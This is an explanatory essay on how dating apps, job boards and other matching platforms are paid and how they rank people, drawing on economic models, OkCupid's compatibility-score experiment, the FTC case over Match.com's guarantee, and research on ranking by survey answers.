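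### Why a monopoly may hold back better technology

In *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) find that when users value the service highly, a matchmaker with more power over its prices invests less in quality. The more a monopoly earns from each subscriber, the more it loses when one of them finds a partner and cancels. Economists often expect a firm with more pricing power to invest more in quality, because it can charge for the improvement.

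In the earlier example of a $20 monthly subscription, doubling the monthly chance of a lasting match from 10% to 20% halved the platform's income from each user. Suppose each user costs the app $5 a month and nobody will pay more than $20 a month for any dating app. A monopoly then makes a profit of $150 per user from the slower service and only $75 from the faster one.

Now suppose two such apps undercut each other until both charge $5 and make no profit, so neither has anything to lose from shorter searches. If one of them doubles its monthly chance, it can charge almost $10. Its users pay slightly less in total than before and find a partner five months sooner, while the app earns almost $25 from each of them. The example depends on the $20 limit, because a monopoly that could charge $40 for the faster service would earn $175 from each user and would also want to speed up its service.

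Network effects weaken the pressure from rivals. People prefer an app with many other users, but good matching makes users leave sooner. If 1,000 people join each month and stay for ten months on average, the app has 10,000 users at any time. If better technology cuts the average stay to five months, it has only 5,000, and a newcomer may choose a slower app that still has 10,000. Wu and colleagues find that network effects typically encourage matchmakers to keep users longer, which can make matching less precise.

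Competing matchmakers also have less reason to improve their technology when most users are patient. Someone who wants to marry soon will pay a high price for a service that promises a quick result, but someone in no hurry can stay on a cheap, less effective service and switch when they feel ready to settle down. Platforms may also compete on fees instead of matching. In the model, for example, when men value an app more than women do, rivals compete for women by charging them less.

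*Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by Wu and Padmanabhan, describes a senior recruiting executive who complained to them that the firm's technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them. The firm then experimented with less effective technology. This is a rare account of a matchmaker choosing to match people worse, but it is second-hand, and the article neither names the firm nor gives the result. Wu and Padmanabhan also say they are not accusing matchmakers in general of deliberately providing poor technology.

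### When disappointed users can leave

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) presents a more optimistic model. Each user gets a benefit *u* between 0 and 1 from a match, and then wants to search again with probability *q*. Users who get nothing give up on the site, and users with a perfect partner have no reason to return, so *q* is zero in both cases. In the paper's main example, *q* = *u*(1 − *u*), which is highest when *u* is 0.5. A monopoly seeking the most return visits would therefore try to give everyone a partner half as good as a perfect one.

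The "price of anarchy" in the title is the total benefit users get from such a platform, divided by the most they could get. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that this ratio can't fall below a certain level, however many users the platform has. In the example that level is 18%, so the proof doesn't rule out users losing as much as 82% of the possible benefit.

They then add competition. A user who wants to search again returns to the same site with probability *u* and otherwise goes to a rival. In each later period, a user who has gone to a rival comes back with a small probability *ε*, and a lower *ε* stands for stronger competition. The share of time that a user spends searching on the site is

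*q* / [1 + *q* + *q*(1 − *u*)/*ε*]

If *ε* is 0.1, the site does best by giving users a benefit of about 0.71. If *ε* is 0.01, the best level is 0.90, and it approaches 1 as *ε* approaches zero. Strong enough competition therefore leads a selfish site to find users the best partners it can.

This happens only because badly served users are more likely to leave. If users couldn't tell how well the site had served them, the same share would go to a rival whatever the site did. The 1 − *u* in the formula would then be a constant, and the site would again do best at 0.5, no matter how strong the competition.

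Abeliuk and colleagues also ran an experiment with 287 people, using slot machines in place of partners. In each of ten rounds, participants could keep their machine, ask for another, or quit and receive 6 cents for every remaining round. One algorithm assigned machines to maximise everyone's payoffs, while a selfish one maximised requests for a new machine. An earlier version of the paper (2019) reports that the selfish algorithm paid people less than random assignment would have. It also produced at least 50% more requests for a new machine, but its users were not significantly more likely to quit.

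That is discouraging for anyone who expects unhappy users to leave, especially since participants saw their payoff after every round. But staying may not have been a mistake, because where good machines were scarcest, people under the selfish algorithm earned on average exactly what they would have received for quitting. The algorithm had no information about the payment for quitting, but learned from people's choices how little it could give them. If a real platform learns in the same way, a better alternative should force it to treat users better. The experiment didn't test this, because the payment was always 6 cents and no second algorithm competed for the participants.

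### Rivals that show fewer people

Platforms can compete by offering different services. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) starts from a puzzle about two dating sites. Match.com gave users unlimited access to profiles, while eHarmony let them see and contact only a few people, yet eHarmony's customers paid 25% more on average.

In the model, everyone meets *N* people from the other side and makes an offer to at most one of them. A couple forms only if two people choose each other. Meeting more people gives a user a better favourite, but that favourite has also met more people, so the chance that they choose the user back, 1/(*N* + 1), is lower.

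Suppose a partner's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who gets no value from being single and meets one person has a 50% chance of being accepted by a partner worth 0.5 on average, so the expected benefit is 0.25. If everyone meets ten people, the favourite is worth 0.91 on average, but the chance of being accepted is only 9%, so the expected benefit falls to 0.08. Someone who is fairly happy alone, and values being single at 0.8, does best when everyone meets about four people, because most potential partners would be no better than being single.

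The two kinds of user therefore choose different sites. People who dislike being single pay extra for the site that shows fewer profiles, where other users are also keener to accept a match. The rest prefer the larger selection. Both sites can survive despite network effects that favour the bigger one. Halaburda and colleagues suggest that headhunters and estate agents can charge more than open listings for the same reason.

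In more recent simulations in *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes*, the chance of a match also falls as more users join. Impatient users could therefore leave the large, slow app in Wu and colleagues' model for one with a smaller selection, provided they recognise that it might suit them better. But a user would also see a short list if an app were holding good candidates back. The 25% premium doesn't settle which sites served people better, since eHarmony also advertised a superior matching algorithm, and customers may have paid for that promise.

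Competition can even make sorting worse. In Wittbrodt's model, a monopoly charges different fees to separate more desirable people from less desirable ones. In *Competing Matchmaking* (2013), a matchmaker can win all of a rival's customers by charging slightly more, because the higher price attracts more desirable people and everyone else follows them. Matchmakers must then set prices to keep their customers as well as to sort them. Two competitors may serve more people than a monopoly would but produce matches with a lower total value.

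### What a user can learn from one search

Most of these models assume that users know roughly how good each service is. Suppose one service gives its users a 10% monthly chance of a lasting match and another gives them 5%, and nobody gives up. After ten months, 35% of users on the better service are still searching, compared with 60% on the worse one.

A user who has had no success in ten months has therefore learned little. If they started out thinking they were equally likely to be on either service, they should now put the chance of being on the worse one at 60/(60 + 35), or 63%. They would need about 55 months without a lasting match to be 95% sure. By then, only 6% of the worse service's users would still be searching, so very few people would ever have enough evidence.

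Real users face a harder problem because they don't know that the chance must be either 10% or 5%. The overconfident users described earlier also keep expecting to succeed next month.

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Medical treatment is a common example, because a patient who recovers may never know whether the treatment was necessary. A restaurant meal is an experience good, because diners know afterwards whether they enjoyed it. A dating app has features of both, because users can tell whether a date went well but never find out whom the app could have shown them instead.

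Dates are more frequent than lasting matches, so users can judge a platform sooner by counting dates. But that count may mislead them. A user who relied on it would think the platform described by Antler and colleagues excellent, because it introduces people quickly, even though it has no reason to find out who suits whom.

Reviews could solve the problem if every user wrote one, because a group can learn what one person can't. If 100 users of each service reported back after ten months, about 35 from the better service and 60 from the worse one would still be searching, and the difference would be obvious. But people choose whether to write reviews, and those still searching may be more likely to do so. Suppose half of them write one, compared with a tenth of those who have found a partner. About 73% of the better service's reviews would then come from people without a partner, compared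 with 88% for the worse one. Both services would look bad, and a modest difference between them in who writes reviews could hide the gap.

### OkCupid's false compatibility scores

A platform can also influence how users judge the people it shows them. OkCupid calculates a "match percentage" for each pair of users from their answers to its questions. Its co-founder Christian Rudder wanted to know whether the score worked only because people believed it. Rudder (2014) explains in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that the company told pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%. It also told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. OkCupid gave users the correct scores after the experiment.

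According to Malysz (2016), OKCupid users who correctly saw a match score of 30% sent a first message 14.2% of the time, and about 10% of those messages led to a conversation of at least four messages. When the app showed 90% for equally poor matches, users sent a first message 16.9% of the time, and 17% of those messages led to a conversation. Multiplying these rates gives about 14 conversations per 1,000 opportunities with the true score and 29 with the false one, roughly double.

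Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) gives 16% for good matches that the app labelled as bad. Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures* gives 20% for good matches labelled accurately.

| Chance that a first message led to a conversation | App showed 30% | App showed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True score 30% | About 10% | 17% |
| True score 90% | 16% | 20% |

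The displayed score had about as much effect as the true one. Raising only the displayed score increased the success rate by 7 percentage points for bad matches and 4 for good ones. Raising only the true score increased it by 6 points when the displayed score was low and 3 when it was high. Refinery29 concludes that a bad match labelled as good is more likely to succeed than a good match labelled as bad. But the rates were 17% and 16%, and a difference that small can't support the conclusion unless we know how many pairs took part, which Rudder's post doesn't report.

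The experiment gives a reason to doubt that competition keeps platforms in line. If an app can make its matches look better by displaying a higher number, that is an easier way to impress users than improving its ranking. Rudder found a similar pattern in users' exchanges of contact details, although those data were noisier.

But as the sociologist Lisa Wade points out in *Does Homogamy Matter* (2014), four messages are a very short test of compatibility. Users who trusted the score had good reason to keep talking for a while, and many may have discovered the poor fit on a first date. The experiment shows that a platform can influence whom people try, but not that people stay fooled long enough to form a relationship or would fail to notice months of bad introductions.

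### Who owns the alternatives

The number of dating services makes the market look more competitive than it is. Lévêque (2020), in *Everything you always wanted to know about the economics of dating sites*, counted several thousand sites but found that Match Group dominated the market with about 50 brands, including Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and Meetic. Lévêque explains that owning several brands lets a company keep customers who move between services. A user who leaves Tinder for Hinge may punish Tinder's managers but is still a Match Group customer.

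Network effects help to explain why a few companies can dominate. In *Chicken and Egg Competing Matchmakers*, Caillaud and Jullien study two matchmakers that charge only for registration and whose users join at most one. The outcome depends on where users expect everyone else to go. A single firm may take the whole market at a profit, because nobody wants to join an empty service, or competition may remove all the profit.

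Users could also stop online dating. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that no platform can have a true monopoly while people can meet in person. But Lévêque reports that meeting through family, friends, school, work and bars has declined over the past 30 years. Meeting offline is the weakest alternative for gay and lesbian users, since about 70% of same-sex couples in the US met online, more than three times the rate for heterosexual couples.

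Lévêque describes people who flit between platforms, but research cited by Gieselmann found that users treated Tinder and Bumble as almost unrelated products rather than substitutes. Both could be true if many people use the two apps together. Someone who already has both can't respond to a worse Tinder by joining Bumble, and may keep Tinder as an extra chance of meeting someone.

### Discipline without good judgement

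Users may still keep platforms in line even if they can't judge them. Friends notice when a couple met on an app, and the earlier calculation of referrals showed that the conflict could disappear entirely if each couple brought in enough new users. But growth through recommendations isn't always a sign of good matching. *To Make a Profit, Dating Apps Must Leverage Data Differently* (Li and Belo, 2022) describes how dating sites often give users premium features for bringing in friends, and people who recommend an app to unlock a feature are usually still searching for a partner. In one large study at a dating website, carefully choosing how many referrals users needed could bring in more customers and more profitable ones.

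A platform that disappoints enough people will eventually shrink, even if none of them knows what went wrong. Wu and Padmanabhan likewise say that matchmakers who couldn't satisfy customers wouldn't survive for long. Match Group's loss of paying users may be an example, and its new emphasis on user outcomes may be a response. But an app can lose customers for years before it has to change, so this pressure doesn't help someone who is searching now.

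Using several apps at once puts more immediate pressure on a platform. Suppose a user has a 10% monthly chance of finding a partner on an app. If the app cuts that to 5%, the average search doubles from 10 months to 20. But if the user is also on another company's app with its own 10% chance, the same cut lengthens the average search by only 31%, from about 5.3 months to 6.9, because the second app often finds the user a partner first. The first app still gains from delay, but far less than before, even if the user never notices the cut.

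If one company owns both apps, it can cut the chance on each to 5%. The average search then lengthens to about 10.3 months, and the company collects two subscriptions for almost twice as long. Lévêque advises people to subscribe to sites with different owners.

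## Changing what the platform is paid for, and by whom

Competition does little for someone whose search is going badly now, so some researchers propose changing how platforms charge. In INSEAD Knowledge, Wu and Padmanabhan argue that commissions would better align the interests of matchmakers and customers. Where commissions are impractical, they recommend a large upfront fee that covers a long period. Either scheme would replace the monthly income that makes delay profitable, but each would give the platform a new incentive to serve its users poorly.

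### Paying before the search

An app that charged $200 at the start and nothing afterwards would have no reason to delay users' matches deliberately. But its only reason to spend money on improving the ranking or removing fake profiles would be to attract future customers.

A client can ask for a contract that specifies the work, such as Selective Search's, which sets a fixed number of introductions. But the quality of introductions is harder to judge than their number. The firm may meet its quota with whoever is available, much as a builder with a bonus for speed may do careless work.

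Cui and Hamilton avoid this problem by assuming that a platform with a single price keeps showing candidates until the user finds a partner or the pool runs out. The timing of the payment therefore doesn't matter in their model, but in practice someone has to enforce a promise to do so.

They also offer two reasons why apps might prefer subscriptions, even though a single price is at least as profitable when running costs are negligible and all candidates are equally likely to match. First, a subscription always earns at least 37% of the profit from a single price, and nearly all of it when users are very patient, without requiring anyone to commit to anything. Second, in their numerical examples, subscriptions become more profitable than a single price as the gap between the most and least promising candidates widens, because the platform can show the least promising ones first. An app that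 already does this could lose money by switching to a single price.

### Letting the monthly price fall

A platform could keep monthly billing but charge less the longer someone has been searching. Suppose a partner is worth $1,000 to a user at the start and, as the user loses patience, this value falls at the same rate as users find partners. Suppose also that running costs are zero and there is no shortage of candidates. According to Cui and Hamilton's formulas, the best fixed subscription earns $250 per user, and half of users give up before finding anyone. A single price of $500 earns twice as much, and everyone keeps searching until they find a partner.

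A subscription whose price fell in step with the user's patience would also earn $500, because nobody would have a reason to stop paying. Cui and Hamilton use much the same equivalence in their proofs, rewriting the single price as a stream of payments that shrinks over time.

The falling price weakens the platform's motive for delay but doesn't remove it. At a constant price, cutting a user's monthly chance of a lasting match from 20% to 10% doubles the platform's expected income from that user. If the price instead starts at $56 and falls by a fifth each month, the same cut raises expected income from $156 to $200, a gain of only 29%.

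The trouble comes later in the search, because by the twelfth month the price has dropped below $5. If each user costs the platform $5 a month, it loses money on this one and is better off if they leave, with or without a partner. It would do better to concentrate on newcomers, even though people who have searched for a year probably need more help. And if someone who returns after a break-up starts again at $56, the platform gains from couples who don't last, as does the one Antler and colleagues describe.

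### Paying for a lasting match

Under a success fee, the platform earns nothing until the user has found somebody. It has no reason to prolong the search, but it does have a reason to reject clients who are unlikely to find a match. Suppose a matchmaker charges $1,000 for a lasting match and spends $100 a month on each client. A client with a 30% chance of finding a match each month brings in $300 a month on average, while one with a 5% chance brings in $50, so the matchmaker turns the second client away. It isn't obvious whether this is worse than charging that person for years, as a subscription app would.

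The matchmaker may also rush the clients it does accept. Estate agents work on commission, and they know more about the housing market than most of their clients. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared homes agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for observable differences.

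On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price would get all of that when selling their own house, but only about $167 of it when selling a client's, which hardly pays for another week and a half of viewings.

Other researchers dispute the size of this effect. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, found that the premium disappears once they account for the text of the listings. The text contains information about the homes that the usual data leave out, so agents may simply own nicer houses than those data suggest. In an earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), agents in Phoenix and Atlanta also seemed to get 3% to 4% more for their own homes until the analysis included the text.

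*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* used detailed data on properties and sellers and still found a premium, but of only about 1.6%, or $3,200. Agents' spouses, siblings and parents got about as much. The premium was smaller where public records had more detail about the property, which suggests that some of it comes from better information. The theory that commissions encourage hasty sales is sound, but the loss to clients may be less than half of Levitt and Syverson's estimate, or even close to nothing.

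Matchmaking could be worse in this respect. An estate agent's commission rises a little with the sale price, but a flat fee for a marriage is the same whether the couple are very happy or barely compatible, so the matchmaker earns nothing extra by waiting for a better candidate. If the fee is due when two people start dating, the matchmaker may even gain from a relationship that soon fails, because both clients might come back and pay again.

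Making the fee payable only after two years together would fix that, but by then the platform may have lost track of the couple. Two people who meet on an app can swap phone numbers, delete their accounts and say they never found anyone, and they have a good reason to do so if they owe $1,000 each. Haanwinckel and colleagues explain that online labour platforms can collect a share of workers' earnings because they also process the payments and settle disputes, which both sides find useful. A couple has no such reason to keep an app involved, and checking up on former users would intrude on their private lives.

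A smaller success fee on top of a subscription would be easier to collect, but might not change much. If everyone eventually finds a partner, the platform will collect the fee even if it ranks people badly, and a slow search still brings in more subscription payments. The platform earns extra success fees from better matching only when it finds partners for people who would otherwise have given up. Suppose one in ten of those still single quits at the end of each month.

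| Monthly chance of a lasting match | Subscription income per user at $20 a month | Users who find a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $105 | 53% |
| 20% | $71 | 71% |

The success fee would have to exceed $180, or nine months' subscription, before the better ranking became more profitable.

### Match.com's six-month guarantee

A platform can avoid chasing couples for payment by charging everyone upfront and compensating those who don't find a partner. But then the platform decides who qualifies, and it loses money whenever it accepts a claim.

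Match.com, a dating site owned by Match Group, made a promise of this kind until mid-2019. Customers who bought a six-month subscription would get another six months free if they did not "meet someone special". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company over this and other practices. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) includes a price list showing the six-month plan at $19.99 a month, or about $120 in total.

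If the site had honoured the guarantee automatically, it would have had less to gain from delaying matches. Suppose that everyone still single at the end of a six-month term renews for another at the same price. Cutting the monthly chance of a lasting match from 20% to 10% would then raise income per user from about $163 to $256, or by 57%. If every second term were free, the same cut would raise it only from $129 to $167, or by 30%.

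But customers had to meet several conditions, which the FTC alleged Match.com had not adequately disclosed:

- They needed a public profile with a main photo that Match.com had approved within seven days of purchase.
- They had to email at least five different subscribers each month.
- They had to claim the free term on a special "progress page" during the last week of the subscription.

Some of these rules have a reasonable purpose. A guarantee creates moral hazard for customers too, because someone promised a free extension may put less effort into the search, and requiring a photo and a few messages addresses that. But the messages counted only if they went to paying subscribers, and according to the FTC, users could not tell which profiles belonged to subscribers. The one-week window for claims was unrelated to how hard anyone had searched.

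The progress page also asked customers whether they had met "anyone" during the six months. Those who answered yes could not claim, although many thought the question meant meeting anybody at all. One of the company's customer service executives called the question "obviously misunderstood".

Customers who missed the window lost the free term, and the site automatically renewed their subscriptions and charged them for another six months unless they had cancelled. So each successful claim replaced a possible paid renewal with a free one. According to the FTC, customers bought nearly 2.5 million subscriptions with the guarantee between 2013 and 2016 but received only 32,438 free terms, about 13 for every 1,000 purchases. The company billed nearly 1 million of these customers for a further six months.

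We can't tell from these figures how many people lost a free term they deserved. Some had met someone, and others may have tired of the site and not wanted six more months. Match Group rejected the whole case in *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019), calling the allegations "completely meritless" and saying the FTC had offered in 2018 to settle for $60 million.

The company settled for $14 million without admitting or denying the allegations. A Match Group spokesperson quoted by Texas Lawbook said this was 5% of what the FTC had demanded. The company told ConsumerAffairs that the practices had ended years earlier or that the FTC had mischaracterised them. The settlement also covered complaints about cancellation and billing disputes, so the $14 million doesn't measure the harm from the guarantee alone. The FTC said it would use the money to compensate customers, but *Match Group $14M FTC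 Settlement (Match.com)* (Levine, 2026) reports that no refund programme had appeared by 27 November 2026.

A federal judge signed the settlement in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) permits Match Group to offer a guarantee with all three conditions if it discloses them clearly. The order applies to 14 named services, including Match.com, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish, but not to Tinder or Hinge. Clear disclosure helps customers decide whether the guarantee is worth having, but it doesn't give the company a reason to find them a partner. That would take a guarantee that customers can easily claim and that costs the company a significant amount when they don't find a partner.

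### Why customers respond to a guarantee

A guarantee could also help a good platform stand out, since a platform that matches people badly would have to pay more claims. Barach, Golden and Horton (2020), in *Steering in online markets*, tested how employers respond to a guarantee on an online labour market. For a random group of employers, the platform marked some job applicants as guaranteed. An employer who hired one of them and was dissatisfied could get back up to two weeks' pay.

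The platform used a score based on factors such as ratings, hours worked and requested wage to choose which applicants to guarantee. Slides by Barach, Horton and Golden, also titled *Steering in Online Markets*, show that guaranteed applicants had done more than twice as many jobs as the others and asked for about 50% more per hour. They were already more likely to be hired, and the guarantee roughly doubled that advantage, partly at the expense of applicants without one. But employers did not hire more people overall, and the researchers found no evidence that the matches were any better.

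In a second experiment, the platform guaranteed high-scoring applicants for some employers and only recommended them to others. The recommendation steered employers to these applicants just as well as the guarantee did. Barach and colleagues conclude that employers trusted the platform's opinion, and cared less about getting their money back than about what the guarantee implied about the applicant.

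If a free recommendation works as well as a costly guarantee, a platform has little reason to offer the guarantee. The result also shows how much damage a platform could do if it recommended the workers who earned it the most. A platform that takes a percentage of wages has an incentive to favour expensive workers, although in this experiment the guarantee did not noticeably raise revenue per hire. Employers might stop trusting recommendations that kept turning out badly, but an employer who hires once a year would take a long time to notice.

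### What job boards charge employers for

A job board can charge an employer when somebody clicks on a vacancy, applies for it or is hired. Suppose a board is choosing which of three vacancies to put in its one prominent space. The first has an exciting title but disappoints most people who open it. The second has a very short application form, and the third suits the people who see it. The table gives invented results for showing each vacancy 10,000 times.

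| Vacancy | Clicks | Applications | Hires | Income at $1 per click | Income at $5 per application | Income at $300 per hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting title | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | $1,000 | $500 | $300 |
| Short form | 500 | 300 | 3 | $500 | $1,500 | $900 |
| Good fit | 300 | 90 | 9 | $300 | $450 | $2,700 |

The board would choose a different vacancy under each fee. Only the fee per hire leads it to show the vacancy that suits job seekers best, and the other two waste their clicks or applications.

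This changes if employers can bid for the space. If a hire is worth $300 to each employer, the one with the exciting title should pay no more than $0.30 per click, because it needs 1,000 clicks to make a hire. The one with the short form can pay up to $1.80, and the one that is a good fit can pay up to $9. The board then earns the most from the good fit even though it charges per click. As with the $40 dating subscription, the right price removes the conflict, as long as the customer knows what they are getting. A large employer can work out how many clicks it needs for each hire, but a café looking for one waiter can't. The bids also leave out the job seekers' time, because job seekers don't pay for the clicks.

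A job board paid per hire will prefer vacancies that are easy to fill, and an employer can hide a hire just as a couple can hide a relationship. If the new worker soon leaves, the board may collect a second fee for the same vacancy. Charging a share of the worker's pay for as long as the job lasts would reward the board for lasting matches, but it would also give the employer and worker a growing reason to continue without the board.

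Haanwinckel and colleagues compared 20 online labour platforms, most of which handle short-term or freelance work, and found that 17 charged for matches. One of the 17, Thumbtack, actually charges workers when a potential employer gets in touch (a "lead"), which rewards the platform for starting conversations whether or not they result in work. Eleven of the 17 also sold premium memberships to workers, employers or both.

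Premium memberships can undo the benefit of a success fee. The platform in Haanwinckel and colleagues' experiment takes a share of workers' earnings, yet it tried promoting premium members in a way that reduced hiring. The researchers estimate that banning the memberships would raise welfare, defined as what workers produce minus the cost of searching, by 4.2%.

In their model, stronger competition makes matters worse unless such a ban is in place. Platforms cut their fees on matches and make up the loss with premium memberships, which distort the search results further. A success fee therefore gives a platform the right motive only if it can't earn more by selling something else.

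### When the public pays

A government may fund a matching service because it wants people to find matches. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government, for example, launched a matchmaking app in 2024 for single people who want to marry. A service with a fixed public budget loses no income when a couple leaves, and it has fewer users to support. But it doesn't gain from a better ranking either, unless somebody holds it to account, so it has the same weakness as a firm that collects its whole fee in advance.

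The government could pay the operator for each marriage. Hiding a success would be harder than on a private app, because the state already registers marriages. But the operator would then have the matchmaker's reason to concentrate on people who are easy to match. It could also be paid for marriages that would have happened anyway. If 1,000 members marry in a year and 800 of them would have married without the service, the service has added 200 marriages, but a count of members' weddings can't show this. If more people applied than the service could take, the government could admit applicants by lottery and later compare the shares of admitted and rejected applicants who had married.

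Public funding also brings in another party with its own aims. A city that pays for matchmaking because it wants more births may prefer to match couples in their twenties and thirties and give less help to a widower of 60. His interests and the city's would differ even though neither gains from a longer search.

A public app could still help people who never join it, because a free service that matched people reasonably well would give users of private apps a better alternative to switch to. But it would need enough members to be worth joining.

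## Changing what the ranking aims at

Some researchers would leave a platform's prices alone and have its software rank by signs that people benefited, as well as by clicks, likes and replies.

### How a ranking score works

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop attended by staff from seven large content platforms. Such platforms typically estimate how likely a user is to take actions such as clicking on an item, liking it or commenting on it. They multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results. The company chooses the weights, and so decides how much a comment counts relative to a click. The full formula often has hundreds of further terms.

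A dating app could do the same with replies and good dates:

score = weight on a reply × chance of a reply + weight on a good date × chance that the user will say the date went well

Suppose the app is choosing whether to show a user Robin or Sam first. Robin has a 40% chance of replying to the user, and there is a 3% chance that the two will go on a date that the user later says went well. For Sam, the chances are 25% and 8%.

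| Weight on a reply | Weight on a good date | Robin's score | Sam's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 10.4 | 11.4 |

Sam overtakes Robin only when good dates have more than three quarters of the weight, meaning that one good date counts more than three replies. Good dates are much rarer than replies, so a company could add them to its formula and still show people in almost the same order. A full version would also include the chance that Robin or Sam will say the date went well.

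The weights are only one place where a company sets targets. Cunningham and colleagues list three others: the measures used to decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two, a team's goals for the next six to twelve months, and the company's headline goals, such as revenue or daily users. A team could raise the weight on good dates, see the number of messages fall in a two-week test, and have to withdraw the change.

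### Asking people how the date went

An app needs past answers to learn from if it is to predict what users will say about their dates. Hinge has collected them since October 2018 through its "We Met" feature. Hinge's *What is We Met* explains that a few days after two people exchange phone numbers, the company asks whether they went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. If someone doesn't want a second date, Hinge considers that when it recommends new people. Hinge doesn't show the answers to other users.

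Hinge used to treat an exchange of phone numbers as a sign of a date. According to a paper on the Harvard D3 site, Hinge found by this measure that users were eight times more likely to go on dates with people suggested by its "Most Compatible" feature than with its other recommendations. "We Met" lets the company check how many of these exchanges led to a date that either person wanted to repeat.

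Engadget (2018) reported that in early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% had a great date with someone they didn't want to date again. The two questions would therefore give the software different information. Content platforms have had similar trouble with wording. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that people rarely give less than four out of five, and YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out.

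A more serious problem is that people whose dates went well may be less likely to answer. Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date* reported that the questions appeared four days after the exchange, to people who opened the app. Someone who has just had a wonderful date may have less reason to open it. Hinge's *You might get a survey from us* says the company also surveys people who have left, including some who found a relationship. Their answers can improve the ranking only if Hinge links them to the person each respondent met.

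Missing answers can undo the change in the ranking. Suppose people who date someone like Robin answer the survey 60% of the time, while people who date someone like Sam answer 20%. Software that only counts good reports would estimate the chance of a good report at 1.8% for Robin and 1.6% for Sam, and Robin would rank first whatever the weights. The company could correct for the difference in response rates, but only by assuming that people who didn't answer had the same kinds of dates as those who did.

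Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used software to predict survey answers for people they hadn't asked. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions may still improve a feed of hundreds of videos, because the errors partly average out, but they are less useful for choosing dates when someone can go on only one a week.

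Content platforms can survey users about a random sample of what they view, but a dating app can ask only about dates that happened. Those dates are limited to pairs whom its existing ranking introduced and who both agreed to meet. To learn about other pairs, the app would have to show users some unfamiliar kinds of people, much as PEAR tries out niche items.

### Ranking by what people say they want

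On a social network, researchers can ask people about every item and see how a feed based on their answers would differ. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

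The table compares the tweets Twitter's ranking chose with the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary.

| What participants reported | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
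| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones, and they wanted its political tweets less.

The researchers then built each reader a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the reader most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's timeline. But partisanship fell almost entirely because there were fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced these attacks without showing people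 more tweets from their own side.

This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ, but weaker evidence about what a feed based on stated preferences would be like. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the available tweets, and the researchers measured reactions at a single point in time.

Participants had also read each tweet before they judged it, whereas a dating app user who asks for tall non-smokers under 35 hasn't met any of them. The closest equivalent to the Twitter survey is therefore a question asked after the date, as in "We Met", rather than a list of requirements.

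Dating apps may also narrow people's choices if they follow stated preferences closely. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences favoured people's own political side, but they cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which such ranking reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion. An app would have to test which effect occurs among its own users, and much of any harm would fall on the people those users rule out.

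### Measuring the result months later

Short tests can lead a platform to choose the wrong ranking. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook switched off some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen further.

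Both companies were still measuring usage. That may be reasonable for videos, because dissatisfied viewers eventually leave, but it could mislead a dating app even in a long test. Suppose that under one ranking 10% of users leave with a partner each month and 8% give up, while under a better one 20% leave with a partner and 2% give up. After a year, the worse ranking would have more users still active (9% versus 5%) but fewer who had found a partner (50% versus 86%). A company that counted active users would pick the wrong ranking, so it has to ask people whether they found someone.

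If a new ranking raised the share of users with a partner after a year from 20% to 22%, the company would need about 6,500 survey answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If one person in ten replied, it would have to survey 65,000 people in each group, which Tinder could do but a small app could not.

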